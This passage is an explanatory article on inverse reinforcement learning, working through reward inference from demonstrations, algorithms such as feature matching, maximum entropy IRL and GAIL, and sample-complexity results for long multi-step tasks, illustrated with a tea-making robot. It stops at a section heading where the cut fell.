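# Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Human Demonstrations and Its Sample Inefficiency on Long Multi-Step Tasks

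## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what makes a task long?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses recordings of an expert performing a task to infer the reward function that the expert was maximising. It is a branch of imitation learning, the part of machine learning that trains machines on demonstrations, and is mostly used in robotics and self-driving cars. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is a model of travellers' route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips from Google Maps.

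People often complain that IRL needs too many demonstrations, especially for long tasks with many steps. Villin's (2024) ICML slides list sample efficiency among the field's challenges, along with the problem that many different rewards fit the same behaviour. The complaint is hard to assess because "long", "learning the task" and "sample" can each mean several things.

### States, actions and rewards

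Heating a cup of tea is an everyday task with several stages. Someone walks to the microwave, opens the door, fetches the cup, puts it inside, closes the door and sets the timer. *Expanding Spatial and Temporal Context for Robotic Imitation Learning With Scene Graphs* (2026) gives a simulated four-legged robot a version of this task that ends once the cup is inside, and one run takes around 300 time steps.

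A time step is one moment at which the robot can act. The state is a full description of the situation at that step, including everything that affects what happens next, such as where the robot stands, where the cup is, and whether the door is open. A closed microwave looks the same before and after the tea has gone in, so in a task with stages the state must also record which stages are finished. The action is what the robot does at that step, such as moving its gripper two centimetres to the left. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, given the current state and action. For example, pulling the handle usually opens the door, but sometimes the gripper slips off. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

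The reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. A simple one for tea pays 1 at the step when the tea gets hot and 0 at every other step. The return is the sum of the rewards over one run, and the horizon, H, is the number of time steps in that run. Often the sum gives less weight to later rewards, through a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_H

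With γ = 1 this is the plain sum, which is safe to use when the length of the run is known in advance.

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function, and a horizon or discount factor. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward function as given and searches, mostly by trial and error, for the policy with the highest expected return.

### The problem Ng and Russell posed

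In IRL the reward is the missing piece. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*: given a Markov decision process without its reward, and given optimal behaviour in it, extract the reward. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state this formally for runs of a fixed length. The input is a pair. One half is the decision process minus its reward, that is, the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and H. The other half is the expert's policy, π_E. A solution is any reward function r under which no policy beats the expert's:

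V(π_E; r) ≥ V(π; r) for every policy π,

where V is the expected return from a given state and step to the end of the run, and the inequality has to hold for every state and every step.

Many rewards satisfy this definition, including one that is zero everywhere, since it makes every policy optimal. The definition also assumes that the expert is optimal, which people making tea generally are not. An encyclopedia entry, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relaxes this to "(nearly) optimal".

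Ng and Russell studied two cases. In the first, the learner knows the expert's entire policy, meaning what the expert would do in every state, including states the expert never visits. In the second, which they considered more realistic, the learner has only a finite set of demonstrations. A demonstration here is one recorded run of the task by the expert from start to end, also called an expert trajectory. The number of demonstrations is an issue only in the second case.

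### Copying the actions instead

Behaviour cloning is a simpler way to learn from demonstrations than IRL. It uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each state. An engineer collects the recorded states and actions, picks a model such as a neural network and an error measure such as the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions, and adjusts the model until the error on the recordings is small. This requires no reward, no knowledge of how the kitchen responds and no practice in it. It also doesn't assume that the expert's actions were good. Behaviour cloning is the standard baseline for IRL, and an IRL method that needs as many demonstrations must have some other advantage to justify its added complexity.

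A well-known weakness of behaviour cloning is that small mistakes can carry the learner into states that no demonstration showed, where it makes worse mistakes. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) contrast behaviour cloning, which matches the expert one action at a time, with IRL methods, which match behaviour over many steps.

The older argument for learning a reward is that it can transfer to new situations. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A copied policy might contain "turn right at this intersection", which doesn't help at an intersection the expert never reached. A reward that favours high speed limits and few stop signs applies to any street. Rewards can also transfer between different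 bodies. The four-legged robot in the tea task nudges the microwave door open with its body. It could hardly have copied that movement from a person, but a person's reward for hot tea would still suit it.

Economists rely on the same property. Denmark has long had some of the highest taxes on new cars in the world, and the rates have varied so little that economists cannot tell directly from past data what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how economists inferred Danish consumers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what the same people would do under other rates. They could not have computed this from a copied policy such as "people in this situation keep the old car".

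A person can also read a reward. Metelli and colleagues list this as a benefit separate from transfer, since the reward gives explicit information about the expert's motives. They add that people are uncomfortable when asked to describe their intent and much happier to show the behaviour they think is right. The obvious alternative to inferring the reward is writing it by hand, which is often hard. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng pointed out in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that it is difficult to specify exactly how the various things a driver wants should trade off against each other.

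### Three meanings of "long"

The most literal measure of length is H, the number of time steps. It is easy to define, but it depends on how often the controller acts, so it can change even when the task does not. *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, runs some of its robots at 5 steps a second and others at 15, so a minute of work is 300 steps on the first kind and 900 on the second. The count can be ambiguous even on one robot. In *Foresight* (2026), a work on detecting robot failures, successful runs take an average of 93 calls to the policy, or 1,484 control steps, because each call produces 16 steps of motion. A formula for the number of demonstrations that contains H could therefore give answers for these runs that differ by a factor of 16, or 256 if it contains H², depending on which figure is used.

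Roboticists usually call a task long when it has many sub-tasks, stages that the robot must finish one after another. *LADDER* defines a task's horizon as the number of sub-goals in the instruction, from 1 to 10, and limits time steps separately. In an example from *LoLA* (2025), the robot must open a microwave, put in a bowl of milk, close the door and set the timer for ten seconds. *ManiLong-Shot* (2025) divides the handling of one object into three phases (before contact, grasp, after contact) and calls a task long if it has more than three phases, as when the robot must also handle a second object. Under this definition, carrying a single object is not a long task, even over a great distance.

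The two measures tend to rise together. For the *RoboCerebra* benchmark, Han, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had human operators carry out extended sequences of sub-tasks in simulation, and the resulting runs were about six times as long as those in existing benchmarks. But a task can be long by one measure and short by the other, as the corridor shows, and there is no reason to expect the two to affect learning in the same way. An extra stage brings new objects and new things to get wrong, whereas extra steps down a corridor repeat one simple decision.

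Theorists often use a third measure of length, the discount factor γ. Discounting with γ below 1 is equivalent to giving the run a 1−γ chance of ending after every step. The expected length is then on the order of 1/(1−γ) steps, and rewards much further off than that hardly matter. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, gives an example with steps of 0.1 seconds and γ = 0.95, where the agent looks about 20 steps, or 2 seconds, ahead. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* instead uses a half-life, the number of initial steps that carry half of the total weight. This is ln(1/2)/ln γ, which is between 13 and 14 steps for γ = 0.95.

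Two seconds is not much for making tea. Suppose the only reward is 1 for hot tea at step 300. Seen from the first step, that reward is worth γ²⁹⁹:

| γ | Steps that matter, 1/(1−γ) | Present value of hot tea at step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.74 |

A task is long in the third sense when the discount factor γ is close to 1. If walking takes even a little effort, a person with γ = 0.95 has no reason to get up and make tea, because the reward comes so late that it is discounted to almost nothing. The task still has 300 steps and half a dozen stages, but for this person the problem is short.

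The discount factor γ can describe the demonstrator or be a setting that the learner's designer chooses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) deals with experts who share one reward function and differ only in how far ahead they look. Xu and colleagues use "effective horizon" for the discount factor or horizon that an IRL algorithm uses, which may differ from the expert's.

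### Two goals and two budgets

IRL can aim at the reward itself or at behaviour as good as the expert's. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir separated the two as "reward learning" and "apprenticeship learning". Someone who wants to know what a person prefers needs the reward. Someone who wants hot tea needs only a policy that earns a high return. The measure of success for the second goal is the imitation gap:

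imitation gap = expert's expected return − learner's expected return,

with both returns computed under the true reward. The learner never sees the true reward, so in practice the people who can compute the gap are researchers who wrote the reward into a simulator themselves.

A small gap does not require the right reward. Abbeel and Ng noted that their algorithm performs close to the expert even though it may never recover the expert's reward function. In the kitchen, one candidate reward gives 1 point for hot tea, and another gives a sixth of a point the first time the robot completes each of the six stages, in order. If the microwave is the only way to heat anything, the demonstrated run gets the maximum score under both, and a robot trained on either will make the tea. But if the robot moves to a kitchen with a broken microwave and a working kettle, it should use the kettle under the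 first reward, while under the second it should put the cup in the broken microwave and shut the door. Reaching the second goal therefore does not guarantee the transfer that made a reward attractive.

IRL can use two kinds of samples, demonstrations and environment steps. Demonstrations take up the expert's time, while environment steps are the learner's own practice in the real world or a simulator. Behaviour cloning uses no environment steps, but most IRL algorithms alternate between adjusting the reward and retraining a policy to maximise it, which can take a great many. Gammelli and colleagues note that demonstrations can be costly and slow to obtain, and that practice can be costly or unsafe, though a good simulator makes it cheap.

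Theorists sometimes count units smaller than a whole demonstration. Xu and colleagues count single pairs of a state and the expert's action in it, so one run of the tea task would supply 300. Metelli and colleagues let the learner choose any state and see what the expert does there, which is impossible with recorded demonstrations alone. Dividing by H is not enough to convert a result in either unit into a number of demonstrations, because the 300 pairs in one run all come from the same trip across the same kitchen.

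Whether IRL is sample-inefficient on long tasks therefore depends on what counts as a sample and what makes a task long. Suppose an algorithm could match a person's tea-making from five recordings and ten million steps of practice. That is very efficient for someone with a fast simulator and an expensive expert, but someone with only a real robot running at 15 steps a second would need more than a week of nonstop practice. If five recordings were still enough when the robot's clock ran twice as fast, the algorithm would be insensitive to the number of time steps, but we still wouldn't know how many recordings it would need if the robot also had to add milk.

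## How do the algorithms get from demonstrations to a reward function?

Most IRL algorithms find a reward by repeated guessing. The loop that Gammelli and colleagues describe runs until the reward and the policy both settle down. Broken into four steps, it goes like this:

1. Guess a reward function.
2. Find a policy that earns a high return under that reward.
3. Run the policy and compare its behaviour with the demonstrations.
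4. Adjust the reward so that the demonstrations do better by comparison, and go back to step 2.

The algorithm uses environment steps to search for a policy, and it starts that search again with each new guess at the reward function. It uses the demonstrations only for comparison with the policy's behavior, and it can reuse the same recordings in every round.

### Four ways to adjust the reward

When the learner knows the expert's whole policy and all the transition probabilities, Ng and Russell's method needs no loop. With a finite number of states, a reward is a list of numbers, one per state, and the expected return of any fixed policy is a linear function of that list. The requirement that the expert's action be at least as good as any other therefore becomes a set of linear inequalities, one for each state and alternative action. Many rewards satisfy them all, so Ng and Russell choose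 the one that maximises

Σ_s [Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, best other action)] − λ·Σ_s |r(s)|

with a cap on the size of each r(s). Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the expert from then on. The first sum favours rewards that make it costly to deviate from the expert, and the second favours rewards that are zero in most states. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves in one go.

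When the learner has only demonstrations, Ng and Russell do use the loop. They write the reward as a weighted sum of hand-picked features and start with a random policy. They use another linear program to find weights under which the demonstrations receive more reward than the policies found so far. They then compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the earlier policies, and repeat.

Abbeel and Ng's feature matching refines this. If the reward is w·φ(s, a), where φ lists the features and w their weights, then the expected return of a policy π is w·μ(π), where μ(π) lists the average total of each feature over a run of π. Gammelli and colleagues call μ(π) the feature expectation. The learner needs the demonstrations only to estimate the expert's feature expectation.

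Suppose the tea task has two features, cups of hot tea and spills, and the demonstrations average one cup and no spills, or (1, 0). The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy, such as standing still, which scores (0, 0). It then finds the weights w, with length at most 1, that give the expert the largest lead in reward over every policy so far. These are w = (1, 0), which reward only tea and give a lead of 1. A robot that maximises this reward makes tea, but the reward doesn't penalise spills. If the robot spills in half its runs, it averages (1, 0.5). The best weights against both policies are now about (0.45, −0.89), and the lead falls to 0.45. A robot that maximises the new reward makes tea without spilling. It matches the expert on both features, so no weights can give the expert a lead over it, and the algorithm stops.

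The final weights make a spill twice as bad as a cup of tea is good. This ratio has nothing to do with the expert. If the clumsy robot had spilled in every run, the two weights would have come out equal in size. The policy is fine regardless, because for any weights w of length at most 1,

|w·μ(π) − w·μ(π_E)| ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖.

If the two feature expectations are within ε of each other, the imitation gap is at most ε, whatever the true weights are. This holds only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features. If the demonstrator was also trying not to wake anyone and no feature measures noise, the robot can match the expert on tea and spills and still slam the microwave door. Ho and Ermon (2016) point out in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that algorithms of this kind generally fail to reproduce the expert unless someone designs the features very carefully.

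If the expert is not optimal, there may be no weights under which the expert's policy scores higher than every other policy, and the algorithm can then return weights that are all zero. Maximum margin planning, a 2006 variant, allows the expert's policy to score lower than some others but adds a penalty when it does.

Brian Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy IRL, from 2008, instead treats the demonstrator as someone who usually does well but not always. For tasks in which actions have no random effects, Gammelli and colleagues give the model as

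P(run) = exp(w·f(run)) / Z(w),

where f(run) adds up the features over the run and Z(w) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Of all the distributions that match the expert's feature expectation, this one has the highest entropy. In other words, it is the most random, so it assumes as little as possible beyond the match. A run whose return is one point higher is e ≈ 2.7 times as probable. If the weight on spills is −2, a run with one spill is about 0.14 times as probable as the same run without it. How often the demonstrator spills is now evidence of how much the demonstrator minds spilling.

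The algorithm picks the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. In each round, it subtracts each feature's average under the current policy from its average in the demonstrations, and changes that feature's weight in proportion to the difference. If the robot spills more than the expert did, the weight on spills goes down. When actions have random effects, the probability of a run depends on chance as well as on the choice of actions, so a later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, counts only the randomness in the choice of actions.

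Ho and Ermon build on the causal version but drop the hand-picked features. In their method, GAIL, a neural network called the discriminator estimates the probability D(s, a) that a given state and action came from the learner rather than the expert. In each round, the learner runs its current policy, the discriminator takes a training step on the new runs and the demonstrations, and the policy takes a small reinforcement learning step with −log D(s, a) as its reward. This reward is high where the learner's behaviour is hard to distinguish from the expert's. The approach is called adversarial imitation learning because the discriminator is trained to tell the learner from the expert while the policy is trained to make this harder.

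If training succeeds completely, the best GAIL's discriminator can do is output D = 1/2 for everything the learner or expert does. The reward is then the same everywhere, so it can't be used to train a robot in a different kitchen. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully count GAIL as IRL, because GAIL does not recover the reward function.

### The min-max objective

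These methods have more in common than their histories suggest. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective behind both maximum causal entropy IRL and GAIL in a form equivalent to

min over r in R, max over π, of: J(π, r) + β·Ent(π) − Ĵ(r)

- R is the set of candidate reward functions.
- J(π, r) is the expected return of policy π if r is the reward.
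- Ent(π) is the entropy of the policy's choice of action, added up over the run. It is high if the policy often acts at random.
- β sets how much that randomness is worth, in units of reward.
- Ĵ(r) is the average return of the recorded demonstrations under r.

The inner maximisation is ordinary reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness. The outer minimisation selects the reward under which the demonstrations fall least short of the best achievable score. The bonus also helps rule out the reward that is zero everywhere. Under that reward the best policy acts at random, so another reward will fit the demonstrations better, provided that R contains it and the expert did not also act at random.

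Each method corresponds to a choice of R and β. When R consists of weighted sums of features, β = 0 gives feature matching and β > 0 gives maximum causal entropy IRL. In GAIL, R contains almost any function, and a penalty that depends on the demonstrations keeps the reward from becoming too extreme.

Ho and Ermon show why some restriction is necessary. If R contains every function and there is no penalty, the learner has to reproduce exactly how often each state and action appears in the data. In a large environment, most states and actions never appear in the recordings, so the learner has to avoid them. A robot trained on five recordings of tea-making would have to avoid every part of the kitchen floor where no demonstrator stepped.

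### Agreement with maximum likelihood

Statisticians would more naturally fit a reward by maximum likelihood, choosing the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. This requires a rule that turns a reward into action probabilities. One such rule is the policy that solves the inner maximisation, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/β), where Q now includes future bonuses for randomness. A demonstrator who behaves this way is called Boltzmann-rational.

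Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the two approaches agree at the population level, that is, with unlimited demonstrations. The min-max loss is then exactly β times the negative log-likelihood, so the same rewards minimise both. With a finite number of demonstrations, the relation is

min-max loss + luck = β × negative log-likelihood.

The luck term is the difference between the value of each state the expert reached and the value expected beforehand, summed over each run and averaged over the demonstrations. If the gripper slips off the microwave handle one time in ten but never slipped in five recordings, the demonstrations were slightly lucky. The min-max objective compares returns, so the learned reward partly reflects this luck. The likelihood depends only on which action the expert chose in each state, so the luck does not affect it. If every run starts in the same state and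 each action has only one possible outcome, the luck term is zero, and the two objectives agree on any number of demonstrations.

Text generation comes close to this case. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes it as a decision process in which each action adds a token (a word or part of one) to the text so far. The current text and the added token determine the next state, so the environment's only randomness is in the opening prompt.

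Where outcomes are random, each objective has a drawback. Luck adds noise to the min-max loss, though this noise averages out as demonstrations accumulate. The likelihood avoids the noise but is generally not convex in the reward, so an algorithm can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The min-max problem is convex, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use this to prove faster rates of learning from demonstrations than earlier work had.

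Their theorem also covers behaviour cloning. Fitting a policy directly by maximum likelihood is equivalent to min-max IRL over the rewards r(s, a) = β·log π(a|s), where π ranges over the candidate policies. This holds for any amount of data, even when outcomes are random. So behaviour cloning and IRL can have the same objective and differ only in the candidates they consider. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) lists as one of the main benefits of IRL that it keeps only the policies that are at least approximately optimal for some reward in a fairly small set. In a task where outcomes aren't random, any saving in demonstrations relative to maximum-likelihood cloning has to come from excluding the other policies, so there is no saving if the set of rewards is so rich that every policy is optimal for one of them.

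### The cost of the inner loop

Narrowing down the policies in this way takes extra work, because the learner has to find the policy that each reward implies. Ho and Ermon's experiments give an idea of how much. They tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using experts trained on the true reward and demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On the hardest task, making a humanoid walk, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behaviour cloning never got past 60% of the expert's performance. Behaviour cloning did better on one task, Reacher. However, GAIL needed about as many environment steps as it had taken to train the expert, so the demonstrations replaced the true reward without reducing the amount of practice.

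Swamy and colleagues prove that the number of environment steps required can be far higher. In a tree of corridors, for example, the learner chooses among |A| actions at every junction and reaches a dead end after H steps. The expert always goes left. Each candidate reward is 1 at a single dead end and 0 elsewhere. A learner that starts at the entrance and doesn't know the layout has to search the dead ends until it finds the one with the reward. Getting within half of the best possible return takes on the order of |A|^H environment steps. With two actions, that is about a million for H = 20 and about 10^90 for H = 300.

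More demonstrations would not help, because the standard loop uses them only to evaluate a policy after finding it. IRL therefore has to solve a series of hard search problems, while behaviour cloning solves the same task from a single demonstration, because the recording shows which way to turn at every junction.

This is a worst case, and real tasks are often easier. Swamy and colleagues note that some problems have planners or controllers that solve the inner loop quickly. How the reward is spread over the run also matters, because a long task is hard to explore mainly when the learner gets no sign of progress along the way. Suppose a robot acting at random completes any given stage of tea-making once in a hundred attempts. If it is rewarded only for hot tea, it has to get through all six stages by chance, which happens about once in a trillion attempts. If it is also rewarded for each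 completed stage, it can master them one at a time.

### Restarting from the expert's states

The demonstrations show which states lie on the way to success. Swamy and colleagues use this information by starting the learner's practice runs in states that the expert visited, a technique called expert resets.

One of their two algorithms works backwards. It places the learner in states from the last step of the demonstrations and finds a good action there. Then it moves to the step before, tries out actions, and lets the policy it has already learned finish the run. By the time it reaches the first step, it has replaced one enormous search with H small ones. The other algorithm trains a single policy for all steps. It picks a random moment in the demonstrations, puts the learner there, tries a random action and follows the current policy to the end. For both, the number of environment steps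 per round is at most on the order of

log(|Π||R|/δ) · H³|A|²/ε²,

where |Π| and |R| are the numbers of candidate policies and rewards, δ is the permitted chance of failure and ε is the permitted training error. Doubling H multiplies this by 8. In the tree, doubling H squares the number of steps.

This saving makes imitation less reliable. Both algorithms guarantee an imitation gap of at most ε̄H², where ε̄ is the average training error, and Swamy and colleagues construct a task where the gap is that large. For example, a learner on a cliff path might fall if its first action is wrong, losing a point at every remaining step. If H = 300 and the learner gets the first action wrong 30% of the time but is perfect afterwards, its training error averaged over the steps is only 0.001, because nearly all of its practice begins safely further along the path. When it has to start from the beginning,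 it loses about 0.3 × 300 = 90 points per run. Behaviour cloning has the same weakness, called compounding error. Standard IRL always practises from the true start, so its training error includes the full loss from these falls, and its gap grows only in proportion to H.

Expert resets can still beat behaviour cloning when mistakes are recoverable. In another of Swamy and colleagues' examples, the learner moves along a grid with three rows and must avoid the bottom row. The expert always stays in the middle row, but the learner's policy for the second step sometimes slips down a row. Behaviour cloning copies the expert's first action, going straight, so it sometimes ends up in the bottom row for the rest of the run. The backward algorithm chooses its first action after testing the faulty second-step policy, so it moves up a row first and loses nothing if it then slips.

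Swamy and colleagues combine the two kinds of start in an algorithm called FILTER to get some of both advantages. It uses an expert reset with probability α and the learner's own states otherwise. They tested it on three simulated walking tasks and two large mazes for a four-legged "ant" to cross. On the walking tasks, each learner had 25 demonstrations, and runs could last 1,000 steps. Behaviour cloning can match the expert in this setting, so they made the walking tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one. FILTER found good policies with significantly fewer environment steps than standard IRL on four of the five tasks. An even mix of starts worked better than pure expert resets for walking, but pure expert resets worked best in the mazes, where exploration is hardest.

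The exponential speed-up is proven for the worst case, and the experiments showed a more modest gain. They also provide little evidence about how much data IRL needs, because Swamy and colleagues chose 25 demonstrations so that data would not be scarce. The method requires being able to reset the learner to any state. Most simulators allow this, but in a real kitchen someone would have to repeatedly put the robot back in front of an open microwave with a full cup in its gripper.

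### When the learner cannot copy the expert

The guarantees for expert resets assume that the learner can carry out the expert's policy. This is often false for robots, because a robot may have a different body from the demonstrator or lack some of the demonstrator's senses. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens without that assumption.

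If the learner knows exactly how the environment responds, an algorithm can choose the policy whose behaviour comes closest to the demonstrations. The error from having few demonstrations then grows only linearly with the number of steps in the task, so a shortage of demonstrations is not the main obstacle. But the algorithm has to compare every pair of candidate policies, which is infeasible for neural networks.

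Jia and colleagues proved a lower bound in 2024 that has been applied to IRL algorithms that learn by acting in the environment. It shows that for some tasks with H steps and two actions per step, and some sets of up to 2^H candidate policies that exclude the expert's, finding a policy within 1/4 of optimal takes about as many queries as there are candidates. This is true even if the learner may try any action in any state, or ask how good any action would be if the expert took over afterwards. In practice, IRL algorithms have much less information than that. So without a further assumption, no IRL algorithm whose number of environment steps grows at most polynomially in H can avoid compounding errors in the worst case.

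The assumption that Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose is called reward-agnostic policy completeness. It relies on the advantage A(s, a), which is how much the learner's expected return would rise if it took action a in state s and then went back to its current policy. For a given current policy and reward, the completeness error is

E[max over a of A(s, a)] − max over π′ in Π of E[A(s, π′(s))],

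with both averages taken over the states that the expert visits. The first part is the largest improvement that any choice of actions could bring, including actions the learner cannot perform. The second is the largest improvement available within Π, the set of policies the learner can carry out. ε_Π is the largest value this difference takes for any policy in Π and any reward in R. It lies between 0 and H, and the condition holds approximately if it stays bounded as H grows.

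This condition is weaker than requiring the learner to copy the expert. If nudging the microwave door open puts the four-legged robot in as good a position as pulling the handle would, the difference in technique adds nothing to ε_Π. The condition fails when the learner has no good substitute for an important step, such as lifting the cup.

With unlimited demonstrations, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues' reset-based algorithm, GUITAR, then satisfies

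imitation gap ≤ H·ε_Π + H²·ε + H·√(ln|R| / n).

Here ε is the error in the policy search and n is the number of times the algorithm has updated the reward, not the number of demonstrations. More updates shrink the last term and more practice shrinks the middle one, but neither reduces H·ε_Π, which reflects what the learner cannot do.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues point out that setting ε = 1/H makes the middle term linear in H, so errors no longer compound quadratically. But with rewards between 0 and 1 and H = 300, that term still allows a gap of 300, the most any run can earn. Reducing it to 3 points requires ε = 1/30,000. The bound describes how error grows with task length, but it doesn't guarantee good performance on a particular long task. The condition is also hard to check, because ε_Π is a maximum over every policy and every reward considered.

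A learner that cannot follow the expert may also gain little from practising in the expert's states. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot learning to dunk a basketball. Starting next to the rim is pointless if the robot can't jump that high, and it would do better to learn a layup. They prove that adding starting states from other recordings, such as mediocre runs by the same kind of robot, can help as long as these cover the states that the learner's best achievable policy would visit. In a simulated maze where a barrier blocked the expert's route for the learner only, they found that starting from reachable states worked better than starting from the expert's. The extra recordings change only where practice begins, and the reward update still uses only the expert's demonstrations. Mediocre runs can therefore reduce the number of environment steps needed, but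 they cannot replace demonstrations when the learner has too few to identify a good reward.

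## Why do demonstrations leave the reward function undetermined?

The feasible reward set contains every reward function under which the expert's policy is optimal. Ng and Russell described this set through inequalities that its members must satisfy. For runs of a fixed length, Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a formula that generates the members directly. In the version that Metelli and colleagues use, with the symbols slightly changed, it is

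r_h(s, a) = −c_h(s, a)·1[expert never takes a in s at step h] + V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s′)]

Here 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, and V is 0 once the run is over. The feasible rewards are exactly those given by some choice of V and non-negative numbers c.

The first term penalises actions that the expert never takes. The penalty can differ for each state, action and step. The expert's behaviour shows that the alternatives are no better than the chosen action, but not how much worse they are.

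The V terms move reward around within a run, but the robot's behaviour doesn't affect their total. Suppose V is −0.5 when the microwave door is open and 0 when it is shut. Opening the door then earns 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5 points, and shutting it loses 0.5. A run that ends with the door open loses the half point at its last step. These gains and losses always add up to the value of V in the starting state, so they give the robot no reason to change its behaviour. Setting V and c to zero everywhere makes the reward zero everywhere.

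With S states, A actions and H steps, a reward function that may vary over time consists of S·A·H numbers. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state and step, the formula leaves S·H values of V and S·(A−1)·H penalties to choose, which also total S·A·H. Knowing the expert's entire policy therefore does not determine any of the reward function's numbers and only requires the penalties to be nonnegative.

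### A chain of sub-tasks

The ambiguity remains even if the learner knows nearly everything about the reward in advance. Suppose a person takes leftovers out of the microwave, heats a cup of tea in it, and carries the tea to a guest. Each stage takes 100 steps and must be finished before the next can begin. The learner knows that each stage earns either 1 point or nothing the first time it is completed, that each step of work loses 0.001 points, and that standing still loses none. It only has to find out which stages the person values.

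One demonstration in which the person completes all three stages shows that the last one is valued. If it were not, the person would have stopped earlier and saved at least 0.1 points of effort. But it shows nothing about the first two. The guest's tea is worth 1 point and the whole job costs 0.3, so the person would do all of it for the sake of the last stage alone. Four sets of valued stages remain:

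| Valued stages | Usual situation | Guest already has hot tea |
|---|---|---|
| Serving only | Does all three stages | Does nothing |
| Leftovers, serving | Does all three stages | Takes out the leftovers, then stops |
| Heating, serving | Does all three stages | Takes out the leftovers and heats a cup |
| All three | Does all three stages | Takes out the leftovers and heats a cup |

In the last column, a neighbour has already brought the guest tea made with a kettle, but the leftovers are still in the microwave. Although a robot trained on either reward would have reproduced the demonstration perfectly, here the one trained on the first reward stays where it is, while the one trained on the second clears out the microwave.

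A chain of k stages leaves 2^(k−1) candidate reward functions, so each added stage doubles the number, from 4 for k = 3 to 512 for k = 10. Repeating the demonstration removes none of them, because a person acting optimally does the same thing each time. Adding time steps doesn't change the number either. If the robot's clock runs twice as fast and the penalty per step is halved, a three-stage chain still has four candidates.

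The example's assumptions make the learner's task easier. If effort carried no penalty, the person would lose nothing by going on to the end, and even the value of the last stage would be in doubt. If stages could also have negative values, the person might dislike handling leftovers but have done it for the guest's sake.

### What it costs to work out the set

In the tea example, the learner knew how the kitchen works. The formula for feasible rewards contains an expectation over the next state, so a learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities can't work out which rewards are feasible, even if it knows exactly what the expert does. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an expert who recommends the path to a carrot over the path to some treasure. The expert might prefer carrots, or might prefer treasure but know that it is very hard to reach. The learner has to find out what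 the paths are like before it can tell which rewards fit the advice.

Metelli and colleagues measured how much information this takes. They let the learner pick any state, action and step, and each such query returns one random next state and the expert's action in the chosen state. The learner must estimate the feasible set so well that, with probability at least 1−δ, every reward in the true set lies within ε of one in the estimated set, and vice versa. The distance between two rewards is their largest difference at any single state, action and step, with all rewards between −1 and 1. For the hardest problems, any algorithm that manages this needs on average at least on the order of

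H³SA/ε² · (log(1/δ) + S)

queries. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H³ becomes H².

Two of the powers of H arise because errors add up over the steps. In one of their hard cases, almost every action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, and the system then stays there. One action, which the expert never takes, has a slightly better chance of reaching the good state. If the good state gives more reward at every remaining step, that small advantage is multiplied by up to about H, and a feasible reward must cancel it with a penalty on that action. An error of x in a transition probability can therefore cause an error of about H·x in the reward. To get the reward right within ε, the learner must know the probability to within about ε/H, which takes on the order of H²/ε² tries. The third power appears when the transition probabilities can differ from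 step to step, because the learner must then estimate them separately at each of the H steps.

Doubling H multiplies the bound by 8, or by 4 if the environment works the same way throughout the run. A microwave handle behaves the same way at every step, so the H² scaling is more relevant to most household tasks. With 9 states, 2 actions, 300 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/32, the constants in the theorem give at least 170 million queries if the transitions change between steps and at least 1.1 million if they don't. Metelli and colleagues also prove that querying every combination of state, action and step equally often comes within logarithmic factors of the bound, so choosing queries more cleverly would not help much in the worst case.

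The H³ bound is on single queries to a simulator and an expert, not whole runs, so it doesn't imply that IRL needs H³ demonstrations. The main proof assumes that the learner already knows the expert's policy, so all the required queries go toward learning how the environment responds. An engineer who has an accurate model of the kitchen doesn't need those queries.

The exponent of H also depends on how the error is measured. Lindner and colleagues measure the loss in return from planning with the estimated reward. Their algorithm, which explores without a simulator, needs at most on the order of H⁵SA/ε² samples. Small errors in the reward at each step can add up to an error about H times as large in the return. Replacing ε with ε/H in Metelli and colleagues' H³/ε² gives the same H⁵.

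### Recovering the set from recorded runs

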